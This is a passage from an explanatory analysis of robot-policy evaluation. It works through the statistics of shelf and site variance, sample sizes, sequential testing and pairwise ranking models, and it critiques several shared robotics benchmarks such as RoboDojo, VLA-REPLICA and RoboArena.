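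The scores depend partly on which shelves the program happens to choose. Let θ be a robot's true success rate on one shelf, averaged over the shelf's tasks, and let σ² be the variance of θ between shelves. The measured rate also varies by luck. If a shelf has M tasks, pᵢ is the chance of success on task i, and the robot attempts each task J times, luck adds a variance of

(1/J) × Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/M²

Let B be the average of Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/M² over all possible shelves. The variance of a shelf's measured score is then σ² + B/J, the variance between shelves plus the average variance within one. A benchmark score is the average over K independently chosen shelves, so its variance is

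(σ² + B/J)/K

More attempts per task reduce only B/J, so they can't bring the variance below σ²/K, which only more shelves can reduce.

Suppose each shelf has five equally hard doors, success rates average 50%, and σ is 20 points, so B is 0.042. With six shelves and one attempt per door, the standard error of the score is 11.7 points. Ten attempts per door lower it to 8.6 points, and unlimited attempts would lower it to 8.2. With 12 shelves and one attempt per door, the standard error is 8.3 points. Those 60 rollouts therefore give a slightly more precise score than 300 rollouts on six shelves, but building a shelf takes longer than closing a door for another attempt.

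The formula also shows how many shelves a comparison needs. To detect a true gap of δ between two robots that use separate shelves, each robot needs about

K = 2(z₁ + z₂)²(σ² + B/J)/δ²

Here z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false positive, and z₂ on the chance of detecting a real gap. Gläßer and colleagues accept a 10% risk and ask for an 80% chance, which makes z₁ + z₂ about 2.49. In the example, with one attempt per door, detecting a 20-point gap requires 26 shelves per robot, and detecting a 10-point gap requires 102. If both robots use the same shelves and each shelf is equally hard for both, σ² drops out and 13 shelves are enough for the 20-point gap.

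The study included 568 rollouts by two robots in labs in two countries. On doors, Spot made 62 attempts on six shelves and Stretch 3 made 130 on seven. On drawers, Spot made 88 attempts on six shelves and Stretch 3 made 288 on eight. An attempt succeeded if the robot opened the door or drawer by at least 10 cm. The last two columns give the smallest true gap that a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting.

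| Task | Spot | Stretch 3 | Gap in points | Detectable gap, separate shelves | Detectable gap, half of shelves shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 71% | 18% | 53 | 33 | 26 |
| Drawers | 88% | 64% | 24 | 23 | 18 |

Gläßer and colleagues call the robots distinguishable on both tasks because the observed gaps exceed the detectable ones. That test is stricter than necessary, because at their 10% level an observed gap is significant if it exceeds 1.64 standard errors, which is about 22 points for doors and 15 for drawers. The 95% intervals are more informative. They run from 23 to 83 points for doors and from 4 to 45 for drawers, so Spot's advantage on drawers could be trivial or very large. With fewer shelves, even the ranking was unreliable, since Spot opened 65% of drawers on one subset and Stretch opened 71% on another.

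Sharing half the shelves lowered the detectable gap by about a fifth. If the formula holds, that reduction means differences between shelves account for roughly three quarters or more of the variance in a shelf's score. But the formula assumes that a hard shelf lowers both robots' success rates by the same number of points. That is doubtful for doors, because Stretch averages only 18%, so a shelf that lowers Spot's rate by 30 points can't lower Stretch's by as much. On the shelves that both robots attempted, Spot opened 86% of doors and Stretch 13%, a much wider gap than over all shelves. Sharing shelves is therefore likely to help less than the formula predicts.

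When two policies are tested in the same lab, the operator can build a random shelf, run both policies on it and take it apart, so the shelf is both shared and new. Evaluators have to choose between shared and new shelves when the robots are in different labs, or when they want to test a new policy on an old shelf that its developers may have seen.

The study provides little evidence about differences between sites. One researcher built the shared shelves in both labs, so the results don't show how differently two teams would follow the same instructions. The lab, the robot and the software also changed together, so the data can't separate their effects.

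### How many sites

The same reasoning works with sites in place of shelves. Suppose S sites each run n rollouts of policy A and n of policy B. Let τ be the standard deviation of A's true lead between sites, and suppose both policies have a success rate near p. The variance of A's average lead is

(τ² + 2p(1 − p)/n)/S

Site effects cancel, so only the policy-by-site interaction and luck remain. The table shows three ways to divide 600 rollouts of each policy if p is 50% and τ is 10 points.

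| Sites | Rollouts of each policy per site | Standard error of A's lead | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 6.5 points | ±28 points |
| 12 | 50 | 4.1 points | ±9 points |
| 60 | 10 | 3.2 points | ±6 points |

With three sites, even unlimited rollouts would lower the standard error only to 5.8 points. Spreading the same 600 rollouts over 12 sites lowers it much further.

The intervals shrink faster than the standard errors because analysts also have to estimate from the data how much the lead varies between sites. Three sites give a very poor estimate, so the interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction, compared with 2.2 for 12 sites.

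Running 10 rollouts of each policy at 60 sites is not clearly better than running 50 of each at 12 sites. With 10 rollouts, the lead measured at a single site has a standard error of 22 points, so organisers couldn't distinguish a faulty site from an unlucky one. With 50, the standard error is 10 points, so they could at least detect a large fault.

Showing that two policies are equally good takes more sites than showing that one is better. Gläßer and colleagues advise choosing the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and claiming equivalence only if the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. Twelve sites will rarely be enough if the chosen difference is 5 points and τ is 10, because even with unlimited rollouts the interval would typically be about ±6 points.

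Organisers also have to decide whether all sites should use the same scenes. Suppose A's lead varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each of the 12 sites runs both policies five times on each of ten scenes. If every site draws its own scenes, the study covers 120 scenes and the standard error is about 4.5 points. If all sites use the same ten, the standard error is about 7.5 points, and adding sites cannot lower it below 6.3. This second floor matters if the results are supposed to apply to other scenes.

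Each site could run the same two or three scenes and draw the rest at random. The shared scenes would make it easier to tell a difficult scene from a difficult site, which would help reveal faulty sites. The random scenes would keep the average from depending on a few layouts.

### When each site has a fixed cost

Adding a site is expensive even before it runs a single comparison. Staff have to buy the objects, calibrate the station, learn the procedure and run reference policies. Let F be this fixed cost and c the cost of one rollout of each policy. A site that runs n rollouts of each then costs F + cn, and a budget of C pays for C/(F + cn) sites. Substituting this number for S in the variance formula gives

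(τ² + 2p(1 − p)/n) × (F + cn)/C

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on n. One, τ²cn, grows with n, and the other, 2p(1 − p)F/n, shrinks. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

n = √(2p(1 − p)/τ² × F/c)

Suppose setting up and checking a site takes 40 hours of staff time, including about 13 hours for 256 reference rollouts. A rollout takes three minutes including the reset, so one rollout of each of the two policies takes 0.1 hours. With p at 50% and τ at 10 points, the best n is √(50 × 400), or about 141. Each site then takes about 54 hours, so 650 hours is enough for 12 sites.

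| Sites | Rollouts of each policy per site | Standard error of A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,767 | 5.9 points |
| 6 | 683 | 4.2 points |
| 9 | 322 | 3.6 points |
| 12 | 142 | 3.4 points |
| 15 | 33 | 4.1 points |

The designs in all five rows each take 650 hours. Three sites are a poor choice, even though they run over 5,000 rollouts of each policy in total, about three times as many as 12 sites do. Fifteen sites are also worse than 12, because setup takes 600 of the 650 hours. The standard error barely changes between nine and 13 sites, so organisers who can recruit only nine suitable labs lose very little precision.

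The best n depends on τ, which nobody knows before the study, but a rough guess is good enough for choosing n. Suppose organisers assume τ is 10 points and use 12 sites. If the true value is 5, their standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 2.1 under the best possible plan. If it is 20, their standard error is 6.0 points, compared with 5.8. A wrong guess affects the precision forecast more than the division of the budget. Organisers who expected a standard error of 3.4 points and got 6.0 may fail to detect the difference they were looking for, so they should use a pilot study or earlier ring trials to check that τ isn't far larger than they assumed.

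Faster setup favours more sites with fewer rollouts each. If a lab already has a calibrated station and trained operators, so that joining takes only two hours, the best number of rollouts per site, n, falls from 141 to about 32. The best n grows with the square root of the setup time, so quadrupling that time only doubles n.

### Stopping early and choosing test conditions

Sequential testing can save rollouts when one policy is clearly better. Evaluators check the results repeatedly and stop once the evidence is strong enough, using a rule that keeps the false-positive risk at the planned level. In a simple version, both policies run once from each scene, and evaluators count only the scenes where exactly one policy succeeds. If the policies are equally good, each should win about half of these.

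Evaluators can use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, to compare this possibility with a specific alternative, such as A winning 70% of the deciding scenes. Each win for A adds ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, to a running total, and each win for B subtracts ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51. Evaluators declare A better if the total reaches 2.77, and stop without declaring A better if it falls to −1.56. These limits give about a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real advantage. Nine straight wins would be enough to declare A better. If A really wins 70% of the time, the test takes roughly 25 deciding scenes on average, whereas a fixed-size study would need about 37.

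The test assumes that A has the same chance of winning every deciding scene, which is false if the policies' relative strength varies between sites. In the three-site example near the start, A leads at the first two sites and trails at the third. If evaluators finish one site before starting the next, the test could easily stop at site 1 with A ahead, and nobody would discover that A trails at site 3. Evaluators can prevent this by running an equal number of scenes at every site before each check.

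Even then, the result applies only to the sites in the study. Three sites may happen to favour A by 6 points when the policies are equally good across labs in general, and running more scenes at those sites would only make the evidence for A look stronger. To support a claim about other labs, the stopping rule should treat A's lead at each site as a single observation and set a minimum number of sites. Evaluators who stop early would then use fewer sites.

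Labs can also save rollouts by choosing the most informative test conditions. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a fine-tuned π0 on three tasks with one UR5e arm. It varied the object's position over a grid of 121 points and used three table heights and three camera positions. The policy ran once in each of the 2,331 combinations that the arm could reach and was graded on how far it got with each task.

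They used these results to simulate shorter evaluations. Each began with 30 randomly chosen conditions. A statistical model then predicted the policy's score under every condition, along with the uncertainty of each prediction, and the software picked the next condition to reduce that uncertainty. With a limit of 100 rollouts, this method typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer rollouts. At about a minute per rollout, that saves 20 to 40 minutes per task.

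Liao and colleagues treat the policy's randomness as negligible, because it behaved consistently when they repeated a condition. A policy that succeeds half the time under the same condition would need repeated rollouts there. The software favours conditions where the model's predictions are uncertain, so evaluators have to average the model's predictions over all conditions instead of averaging the scores they collect. The study measured one policy's performance, so it doesn't show how many rollouts the method would save when comparing two policies.

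With several sites, the model would also have to account for differences between them. If organisers apply a model fitted at one site to another, they assume that a given table height and camera position will produce the same score at both. The 80-point drop between two Franka arms in the SPACE experiment shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. Organisers could give each site its own term in the model, but they would still need random starting rollouts at every new site.

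Choosing conditions well also can't reduce the standard error below the minimum set by the number of sites. Suppose it made 600 rollouts of each policy as informative as 1,000. With τ at 10 points, the standard error of A's lead would fall from 4.1 to 3.7 points at 12 sites, but only from 6.5 to 6.2 at three.

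## Shared benchmarks that host robots centrally or copy one setup

Few teams can recruit a dozen matched sites, so many shared benchmarks try to keep conditions alike instead of measuring how much they differ. Some keep all the robots in one place and let outside researchers test their policies there. Others publish a design for a test cell that any lab can build. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) instead has an organiser send identical objects to every lab and judge the videos that the labs send back.

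Ring trials, proficiency tests and clinical trials suggest six questions to ask of each benchmark. Does a common reference policy run at every site? Does anyone estimate the variance between sites? Do sites run the policies in random order, without telling operators which is which? Does anyone check stations and operators before their results count? Do organisers set rules for stops, faults and exclusions in advance? Does the reported uncertainty account for which sites were chosen?

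### Robots in one place

In October 2025, Yakefu and colleagues described an online fleet of ten robots of four types: the UR5, Franka Panda and ARX-5 arms, and the two-armed Cobot Magic Aloha. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table, such as stacking bowls, sorting books and plugging in a network cable. Entrants download up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, fine-tune a policy and request an evaluation. The host then tells them when the evaluation will run.

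The policy stays on the entrant's computer, which receives camera images over the internet and sends back commands. Yakefu and colleagues chose this setup because they had found it very hard to get someone else's model running correctly on a different machine. But the host has to trust entrants, because it can't check whether the robot is being controlled by the model named in the submission, a different model, or a person.

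Entrants share the robots but run their policies on their own computers, so two teams could get different scores with the same frozen policy if one has a slower connection. The host could measure this effect by asking each team to run a reference policy from its own computer.

Each policy gets ten rollouts per task, or 300 in total. With separate training for each task, π0.5 succeeded in 43.7% of rollouts, π0 in 28.3% and CogACT in 11.7%. A version of π0.5 trained on a mixture of tasks, with about 50 demonstrations of each, succeeded in only 17.7%. The base model's name is therefore a poor guide to the score, since the two ways of training π0.5 gave results 26 points apart.

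A single host doesn't guarantee that the robots stay the same either. Eleven of the 30 tasks run on the Aloha and eleven on the ARX-5, the two types that break down most often. Yakefu and colleagues chose robots that were either durable or cheap enough to replace when worn, so policies tested months apart may run on different arms. The SPACE experiment showed that two arms of the same model can give very different success rates. If the host regularly reran its own π0.5 baseline, it could detect such a change before it distorted the ranking.

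*RoboDojo*, from July 2026, standardises the station more strictly. A frame holds the arms, cameras and lights in fixed positions around the table, and evaluators use an image overlay to restore each starting scene. Policies attempt six tasks on each of three two-armed robots, the ARX X5, Piper and Piper X, with ten rollouts per task. Three people score every recording without knowing which policy it shows, and entrants can appeal against a score. Policies must also pass a check on hidden layouts, which makes it harder to tune them to the public ones.

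Of the ten policies in the first ranking, π0.5 had the highest success rate, at 12.8%. People steering the same robots succeeded every time, so the stations are capable of all 18 tasks. Their success is only weak evidence that the stations are well calibrated, though, because a person who sees the gripper heading 2 cm too far left will correct it.

The main evidence of stability comes from three repeated rounds for three of the policies. The overall success rate varied between rounds with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points for π0.5, given its success rates on the 18 tasks, so the rounds show no sign of variation beyond chance. *RoboDojo* introduces this test as a check of consistency across platforms, but then describes it as three rounds under one protocol and concludes that the evaluation is repeatable. The test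 therefore doesn't show how results from a second host would compare.

The question will matter more if the benchmark grows as planned. Its organisers have published the station's design and plan for academic partners around the world to help run the official evaluations. If partners run their own stations, the ranking will mix results from several sites, and the organisers will need to know how closely those sites agree. Partners could test this by running the same policies, because a team that wants a verified place in the ranking must publish the exact policy it tested.

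*ArmnetBench v0.1*, also from July 2026, uses much cheaper equipment. It has three cells in one room, two with a single SO-101 arm and one with a pair. The parts cost about $359 for a single-arm cell and $477 for the two-armed one. One operator can supervise all three cells and spends roughly ten seconds resetting and scoring each rollout. This made it practical to run seven policies on 12 tasks, with about 30 rollouts per policy on each task and 2,518 in total. π0.5 came first again, with 47.6%.

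All seven policies attempted a given task on the same cell, so differences between cells can't favour one policy over another. This also means that reproducibility between cells "remains unanswered", as *ArmnetBench v0.1* acknowledges.

Testing on one cell doesn't protect a comparison from changes over time. The front camera on one cell was out of position for every policy except MolmoAct 2, and one wrist camera on the two-armed cell was slightly blurry for the same six. If the policies had taken turns throughout, the faults would have affected all seven. MolmoAct 2 came sixth despite being tested without these faults, so they don't explain its low rank, but they may have lowered the other policies' scores. Some objects also wore out during the evaluation, including a carton and the velcro used in the cable tasks, which would put any policy tested late at a disadvantage.

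*ArmnetBench v0.1* releases all the policies it tested, and its organisers plan to run some of the same tasks and policies on several cells. As a first test of whether cells agree, they could run about 100 rollouts of one policy on each of the two single-arm cells, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. By their own estimate, 200 rollouts would take about half an hour of active operator time.

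Earlier hosted evaluations also used several copies of one robot, and such copies can perform differently. The Real Robot Challenge, an online competition, randomly assigned entrants to eight robots. A later benchmark, Train Offline, Test Online (TOTO), also gave researchers remote access to robots with the same hardware. Random assignment prevents favouritism, but the draw can still affect the ranking. If scores vary between robots with a standard deviation of 10 points and each entrant uses only one robot, two equally good entrants will score more than 10 points apart about half the time. Running every entrant on every robot removes that source of error.

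### Copies of one test cell

Publishing a setup's design lets labs test policies without waiting for a host, but each new copy may differ from the original. *REPLAB* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) described an early example, a cell the size of a large box that cost about $2,000. A small WidowX arm hangs from the cell's ceiling and picks up toys. An undergraduate with little robotics experience built one within three hours, starting from an assembled arm.

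Yang and colleagues built two cells and found that the two arms responded differently. They sent each arm to a grid of 25 points on the floor and compared the positions it reached with the targets. One arm covered 87% of the commanded distance and the other 95%, so for a target 20 cm away, the first would stop at 17.4 cm and the second at 19 cm. After a separate correction for each cell, both arms came within 2 cm of their targets across the floor, and within 1 cm near the middle. That accuracy was enough for picking up toys but would not be enough for plugging in a cable.

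FurnitureBench, a later benchmark for furniture assembly, puts AprilTags on the parts. Huang and colleagues count it among the benchmarks that are expensive and laborious to copy. In May 2026 they published VLA-REPLICA, since revised, which is meant to be cheaper and easier to copy. Its parts cost about $1,050, including roughly $200 for the SO-101 arm, $425 for the overhead camera, $150 for the light box and $215 for the objects. The parts list doesn't include a computer to run the policies.

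The benchmark has ten tasks, such as folding a towel, opening a toy oven and pressing a button a set number of times. Eight also have a version with unfamiliar conditions, such as a towel of a new colour or more button presses. Each version has five fixed starting scenes. Huang and colleagues trained nine policies on the same 500 demonstrations and tested each policy in three rounds of one rollout per scene. They then ran four of the policies for one round on the second station described earlier. The table gives success rates in per cent, ± the standard deviation between rounds.

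| Policy | Standard tasks, original | Standard tasks, copy | Unfamiliar conditions, original | Unfamiliar conditions, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 53 ± 5 | 54 | 39 ± 10 | 38 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 42 ± 6 | – | 35 ± 0 | – |
| MolmoAct2 | 39 ± 6 | – | 47 ± 5 | – |
| π0 | 32 ± 3 | 32 | 30 ± 2 | 33 |
| SmolVLA | 29 ± 4 | 28 | 27 ± 4 | 25 |
| ACT | 21 ± 8 | 22 | 8 ± 1 | 10 |
| X-VLA | 13 ± 2 | – | 5 ± 4 | – |
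| Diffusion transformer | 11 ± 5 | – | 8 ± 4 | – |
| Flow-matching transformer | 7 ± 5 | – | 4 ± 1 | – |

The close agreement between the stations is informative only if the rerun could have detected a disagreement. The repeated rounds at the original station show how much scores vary by chance, and they already account for the fixed scenes. Across the four policies, the average score on the standard tasks varied between rounds with a pooled standard deviation of 5.3 points. The original station ran three rounds and the copy ran one, so the difference between their scores for one policy has a standard error of 5.3 × √(1 + 1/3), or about 6.2 points. This assumes that scores vary by chance as much at the copy as at the original.

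With a standard error of that size, one policy's score would have to shift by about 20 points for an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is 3.2 times the standard error rather than the usual 2.8, because three rounds per policy give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance. So the copy could have been 10 points harder for π0.5, and a single round would probably not have revealed it.

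A shift that affects all policies alike is easier to detect, because chance variation partly averages out over four policies and both sets of tasks. The rerun had at least an 80% chance of detecting such a shift of about 7 points or more. The eight differences average 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +5. This is good evidence that neither station is much easier than the other overall.

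The rerun provides much less information about policy-by-site interactions. The change in the gap between two policies has a standard error of about 8.7 points, so the gap would have to change by roughly 28 points for an 80% chance of detection. π0.5 led π0 by 21 points at the original station and 22 at the copy. If the true lead at the copy had been half as large as at the original, one round would probably not have detected the difference.

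With five rounds at each station, or 250 rollouts per policy, Huang and colleagues could have detected a 10-point shift in one policy's score. But two stations are too few to show how much other copies of the setup would differ.

The copy was also tested under favourable conditions, since it ran policies that Huang and colleagues had already trained. A lab that trains its own π0.5 on the 500 demonstrations will get a somewhat different policy, and the standard deviations in the table don't include that variation. If the lab scored 45%, it couldn't tell from that score whether the training or the station was responsible. It could separate the two by also running the original trained policy.

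### Identical objects and central judging

Standard objects have been available to robotics labs for years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed task boards on which robots insert pegs, fasten threaded parts and route cables. But Chen and colleagues note that a lab can use standard objects and still depart from the procedure, or publish only its best results. Competitions avoid this because everyone can watch, but they are expensive to attend and last only a few days. ManipulationNet, which Chen and colleagues announced in March 2026, is meant to provide competition-style supervision to labs testing at their own sites. Its designers include staff of NIST and of ASTM International, which publishes the ring-trial standard E691.

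The kit for one task is a set of steel pegs and a transparent acrylic board with 20 holes. The holes come in five shapes and four degrees of tightness, with the gap between peg and hole ranging from 3 mm down to 0.02 mm. Other tasks involve routing a cable around clips, picking up household objects from a cluttered table, rearranging objects by following written instructions phrased like speech, and building with coloured blocks.

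Centrally made objects can still differ. The acrylic boards have a manufacturing tolerance of 0.02 mm, which is as large as the tightest gap, so the hardest holes could be noticeably looser on one board than on another. To rule this out, the organisers would need to measure each board, as the arsenic test's organisers did with their vials. For the cable task, labs print the board and clips themselves from shared files, so these parts can vary more.

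A lab submits its results through a program called a client, which connects to the organisers' server. The steps make it hard to hide a bad attempt or alter a recording:

1. The lab points a separate camera at the robot and starts the client. The server registers the attempt immediately, and each lab gets only a limited number of attempts in a given period.
2. The server sends a random code, which the lab has to show to the camera. This proves that the recording began after registration.
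3. During the attempt, the server sends any task instructions, so the lab can't practise on them first. It also asks for the hash of randomly chosen video frames. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
4. The client sends a hash of the whole video as soon as the attempt ends. The lab can upload the video itself later, which helps if its connection is slow.
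5. Judges check the code, the hashes and the timing, then score the video by the same criteria for every lab.

Central scoring removes the differences between lenient and strict sites if the judges agree with one another. Registration makes selective reporting much harder than it is for a lab that scores its own rollouts. But the hashes can't prove that the robot acted on its own, and a person steering it off camera might be hard to spot.

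Of the five benchmarks, ManipulationNet has the logistics closest to those of a proficiency scheme. Labs receive the same items, see the instructions only when the session starts, and send their evidence directly to the organisers. But a proficiency scheme tests how accurately each lab measures a common item, while ManipulationNet scores the lab's whole system, including its choice of arm, gripper, cameras and software.

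Suppose one lab's robot inserts 16 of 20 pegs and another lab's inserts 10. The first lab may have a better policy, a more precise arm, more carefully calibrated cameras, or a gripper that holds the pegs more firmly. The reason may not matter to a factory buying a complete system, but a researcher can't tell from these scores which policy is better.

The organisers could use the same infrastructure for a proficiency test by sending a frozen policy to all labs that own a particular arm. The labs would run it through the client, and the spread of their scores would show how much the sites differ. So far, Chen and colleagues have published only preliminary baseline results from the test period, using methods that were each designed for a single task. Those results indicate how hard the tasks are, but they don't measure variation between labs.

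### Answers to the six questions

None of the five benchmarks estimates the variance between sites or reports an uncertainty that accounts for the choice of sites. They differ more on the other four questions.

| Benchmark | Common reference policy | Random order and blinding | Checks on stations and operators | Rules for stops, faults and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table30 | None; one host | Designed but not offered | Scenes matched to reference images | Limit on retries; evaluation resumes after repairs |
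| RoboDojo | None between hosts | Three blinded scorers | Fixed cameras and lights; scenes matched to images | Time limits, safety stops and appeals |
| ArmnetBench | None between cells | Neither reported | Stored camera angles | No time limits; two rollouts removed after faulty resets |
| VLA-REPLICA | Four policies at both stations | Neither reported | Camera and joint calibration | 90-second limit; written success criteria |
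| ManipulationNet | None | Central judges; each lab runs its own system | Standard objects; robots vary | All attempts registered; number limited |

Four of the benchmarks tested π0.5, but it isn't a common reference policy because each team trained its own version on its own demonstrations and gave it different tasks. Its success rates of 43.7% on Table30, 12.8% on RoboDojo, 47.6% on ArmnetBench and 53% on VLA-REPLICA therefore don't show which benchmark has the easier conditions.

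ArmnetBench and VLA-REPLICA use the same model of arm and have six base models in common. Of those six, MolmoAct 2 came third on VLA-REPLICA's standard tasks and fifth on ArmnetBench. The tasks, cameras, training and sites all differed, and any of these differences could have changed the order.

Blinding would be easy to add to a copied cell. In VLA-REPLICA, the operator types in a policy's name, and the evaluation program runs that policy through its tasks. If the program instead chose between coded policies at random before each rollout, the operator wouldn't know which one was running, and a camera that slipped halfway through would affect all the policies.

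VLA-REPLICA also nearly has a performance test for new stations. After the calibration steps, its checklist includes running a policy to "ensure proper behavior", but gives no target score. Huang and colleagues could supply their trained π0.5 and ask each new lab to run it for three rounds. If a station matched the original, its average should fall within about 9 points of the original 53% in 95% of cases. A lab with an average outside that range would have reason to check its setup before testing anything new.

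RoboDojo's partners would have to choose their reference tasks more carefully, because they can learn little about a station from a policy that nearly always fails. Suppose a fault lowered the log-odds of success by 0.45 on every task. π0.5's overall success rate would fall from 12.8% to about 9.4%, and one round of 180 rollouts could easily miss that drop. On two of the Piper robot's tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles, π0.5 succeeded in 11 of 20 rollouts. The same fault would lower that rate by about 11 points, and 100 rollouts of each task would measure the drop with a chance error of about 3.5 points. At the speed *RoboDojo* reports, a partner could run these rollouts in about two and a half hours, but they would check only the Piper station.

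## Shared benchmarks that compare policies in pairs at many sites

Pairwise benchmarks let each site use its own room, objects and tasks. Unlike hosted robots and copied test cells, they need conditions to match only between the two policies being compared. An operator arranges a scene, runs one policy, restores the scene and runs the other. The operator then records a score for each rollout, a preference for one of the policies, or both. A statistical model combines the results from all the sites into one ranking.

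### Local rankings from two labs

For *RB2*, Dasari, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the same pouring experiment in two labs, and the results differed by 20%. They concluded that labs can't reproduce one another's setups exactly, so raw scores from different labs aren't comparable. But if one lab tests several methods on the same robot, their ranking is still informative, and a truly better method should win in most labs. RB2 therefore supplies baseline methods along with its tasks. A lab with a new method runs it and the baselines on its own robot, then submits a local ranking.

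The four tasks are pouring almonds into a cup, scooping, unzipping a lunchbox and fitting a block into a toy. In the local rankings, methods tie unless a significance test separates them. A Plackett-Luce model then merges the rankings by giving each method a positive number called its worth. A method's chance of coming first in any group is its worth divided by the group's total worth. If three methods have worths of 3, 2 and 1, the best one comes first half the time. Labs can submit partial rankings, because the model needs only the order of the methods that each lab compared.

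Dasari and colleagues tested five methods in two labs that had the same model of Franka arm but different cameras and mounts. In both labs, the simplest method, which plans a whole movement from the first camera image, came first or tied for first on every task, and a reinforcement-learning method always came last. The labs agreed less about the rest. On unzipping, one lab ranked all five methods in strict order, while the other couldn't separate the top four. A tie like that can mean that the methods are equally good or that the lab ran too few rollouts to tell them apart.

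The merged ranking for unzipping puts one method fourth, behind two others that neither lab had ranked above it. The two labs' rankings can't justify that result, so the treatment of ties or raw scores probably caused it.

RB2 adds a new method to its global ranking only after an independent group has tested it, which is a useful safeguard. Its main limitation is that it compares training methods rather than frozen policies. *RoboArena* points out that researchers have to retrain RB2's policies at every new institution, so a difference between labs may come from the training. Later policies can attempt new tasks in new rooms without retraining, so organisers can run the same frozen policies everywhere.

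### Turning pairs into a ranking

With only two competitors, the Plackett-Luce model becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Each policy has an ability θ, the logarithm of its worth, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Suppose policy A wins 30 of its 40 comparisons with policy B, and B wins 24 of its 40 with policy C. The odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B and 1.5 to 1 that B beats C, so A's ability exceeds B's by ln 3 = 1.10 and B's exceeds C's by ln 1.5 = 0.41. A's ability therefore exceeds C's by ln 4.5 = 1.50, and the model predicts that A would win 82% of comparisons with C, although the two have never been compared. If they were later compared 40 times and A won only 24, no set of abilities would fit all three results exactly. The estimated abilities would then be those that make the results as a whole most likely.

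Leaderboards often use the Elo scale from chess, which multiplies abilities by about 174 and adds a constant. On that scale, A's lead over B would be 191 points. In June 2026, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*, Spirit AI's policy led the RoboArena leaderboard with 1,924 points and Nvidia's had 1,881. If those are Elo points, Spirit AI's policy should win about 56% of its comparisons with Nvidia's. It would take about 500 direct comparisons to show reliably that a policy with that win rate wins more than half the time.

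### What cancels within a pair

The Bradley-Terry model treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions. Because tasks that are too easy or too hard reveal little about which policy is better, *RoboArena* adds the difficulty of the task, τ, to its own model. Policy A completes a task with probability σ(θ_A − τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and the probability that A succeeds and B fails is

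σ(θ_A − τ) × (1 − σ(θ_B − τ))

This formula also shows what happens to site effects. In the table, A's ability is 1 and B's is 0. The hard site lowers both policies' log-odds of success by 2, and the awkward site lowers only A's, by 1.5.

| Site | A succeeds | B succeeds | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Odds in A's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 50% | 37% | 13% | 2.7 |
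| Hard | 27% | 12% | 24% | 9% | 2.7 |
| Awkward | 38% | 50% | 19% | 31% | 0.6 |

The last column shows the number of comparisons that only A wins divided by the number that only B wins. At the ordinary and hard sites this ratio is e^(θ_A − θ_B), which does not depend on task difficulty or the site effect. The effect of dim light, a slippery table or a hard task therefore cancels if it shifts both policies' log-odds equally. Estimating the ratio still takes longer at the hard site, because about two thirds of the comparisons there have the same outcome for both policies, compared with half at the ordinary site.

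At the awkward site, a policy-by-site interaction reverses the result, perhaps because the wrist camera sits 2 cm too low and only policy A depends on it. Both policies ran in the same scene with the same operator, so the comparison is fair, but only for that site.

Operators' preferences can add another interaction between policy and site. RoboArena lets operators decide what makes one policy preferable, and in 11% of comparisons their preference didn't match the progress scores they gave. Some preferred a policy that moved more swiftly or confidently. These preferences are useful information, but if operators at one university like fast robots and those at another like gentle ones, they can rank the same two policies differently even when each policy behaves identically at both sites.

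RoboArena's full model allows for some interactions. It assumes that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden groups of tasks, called buckets, and gives each policy an offset ψ for each bucket:

P(A beats B) = Σ νₜ σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τₜ) × (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τₜ))

νₜ is the share of comparisons in bucket t. The software infers the buckets from the pattern of preferences, without using the site or the task, so the offsets don't show which policies do better at which sites. With the default of 60 buckets, the model has 420 offsets for the seven policies, 60 difficulties and 60 shares. The study had only 612 comparisons from which to estimate these 540 values. A penalty keeps the offsets small, but the individual values can't be reliable.

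### Judging RoboArena by its own oracle

In the 2025 study, operators at seven universities used Franka arms with the same type of gripper and cameras. A server picked two of seven policies at random, and the policies ran on remote computers so that operators didn't know which ones they were testing. The operator chose a task, ran both policies, recorded a preference between them and gave each a progress score from 0 to 100.

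After each of the 612 comparisons, operators also ran the other five policies on the same task, bringing the total to 4,284 rollouts. *RoboArena* ranks the policies by their average progress score across all these rollouts and calls the result the "oracle" ranking. The pairwise ranking matched the oracle better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation, in which each policy had 44 rollouts on 17 standardised tasks in a narrower set of environments.

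The comparison favours the pairwise method because the oracle comes from the same sessions. Two of the seven rollouts in each session (1,224 in total) count towards both rankings, so a lucky rollout can raise a policy in both. The other five used the same sites, operators, scenes and tasks. The conventional evaluation was judged on tasks it had never included. If the oracle had been an exhaustive test of the conventional evaluation's 17 tasks, the conventional evaluation would probably have been more accurate than the pairwise method.

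There is a good argument for the oracle, since hundreds of varied tasks represent the work of a general-purpose robot better than 17 do. But the experiment mainly shows that comparing policies in pairs can recover most of what testing every policy on every task would find, with less than a third of the rollouts. It doesn't show that the ranking would predict results at an eighth university better than a conventional test would. The evidence is also weak because the experiment included only seven policies. A correlation of 0.9 between two sets of seven scores has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.99.

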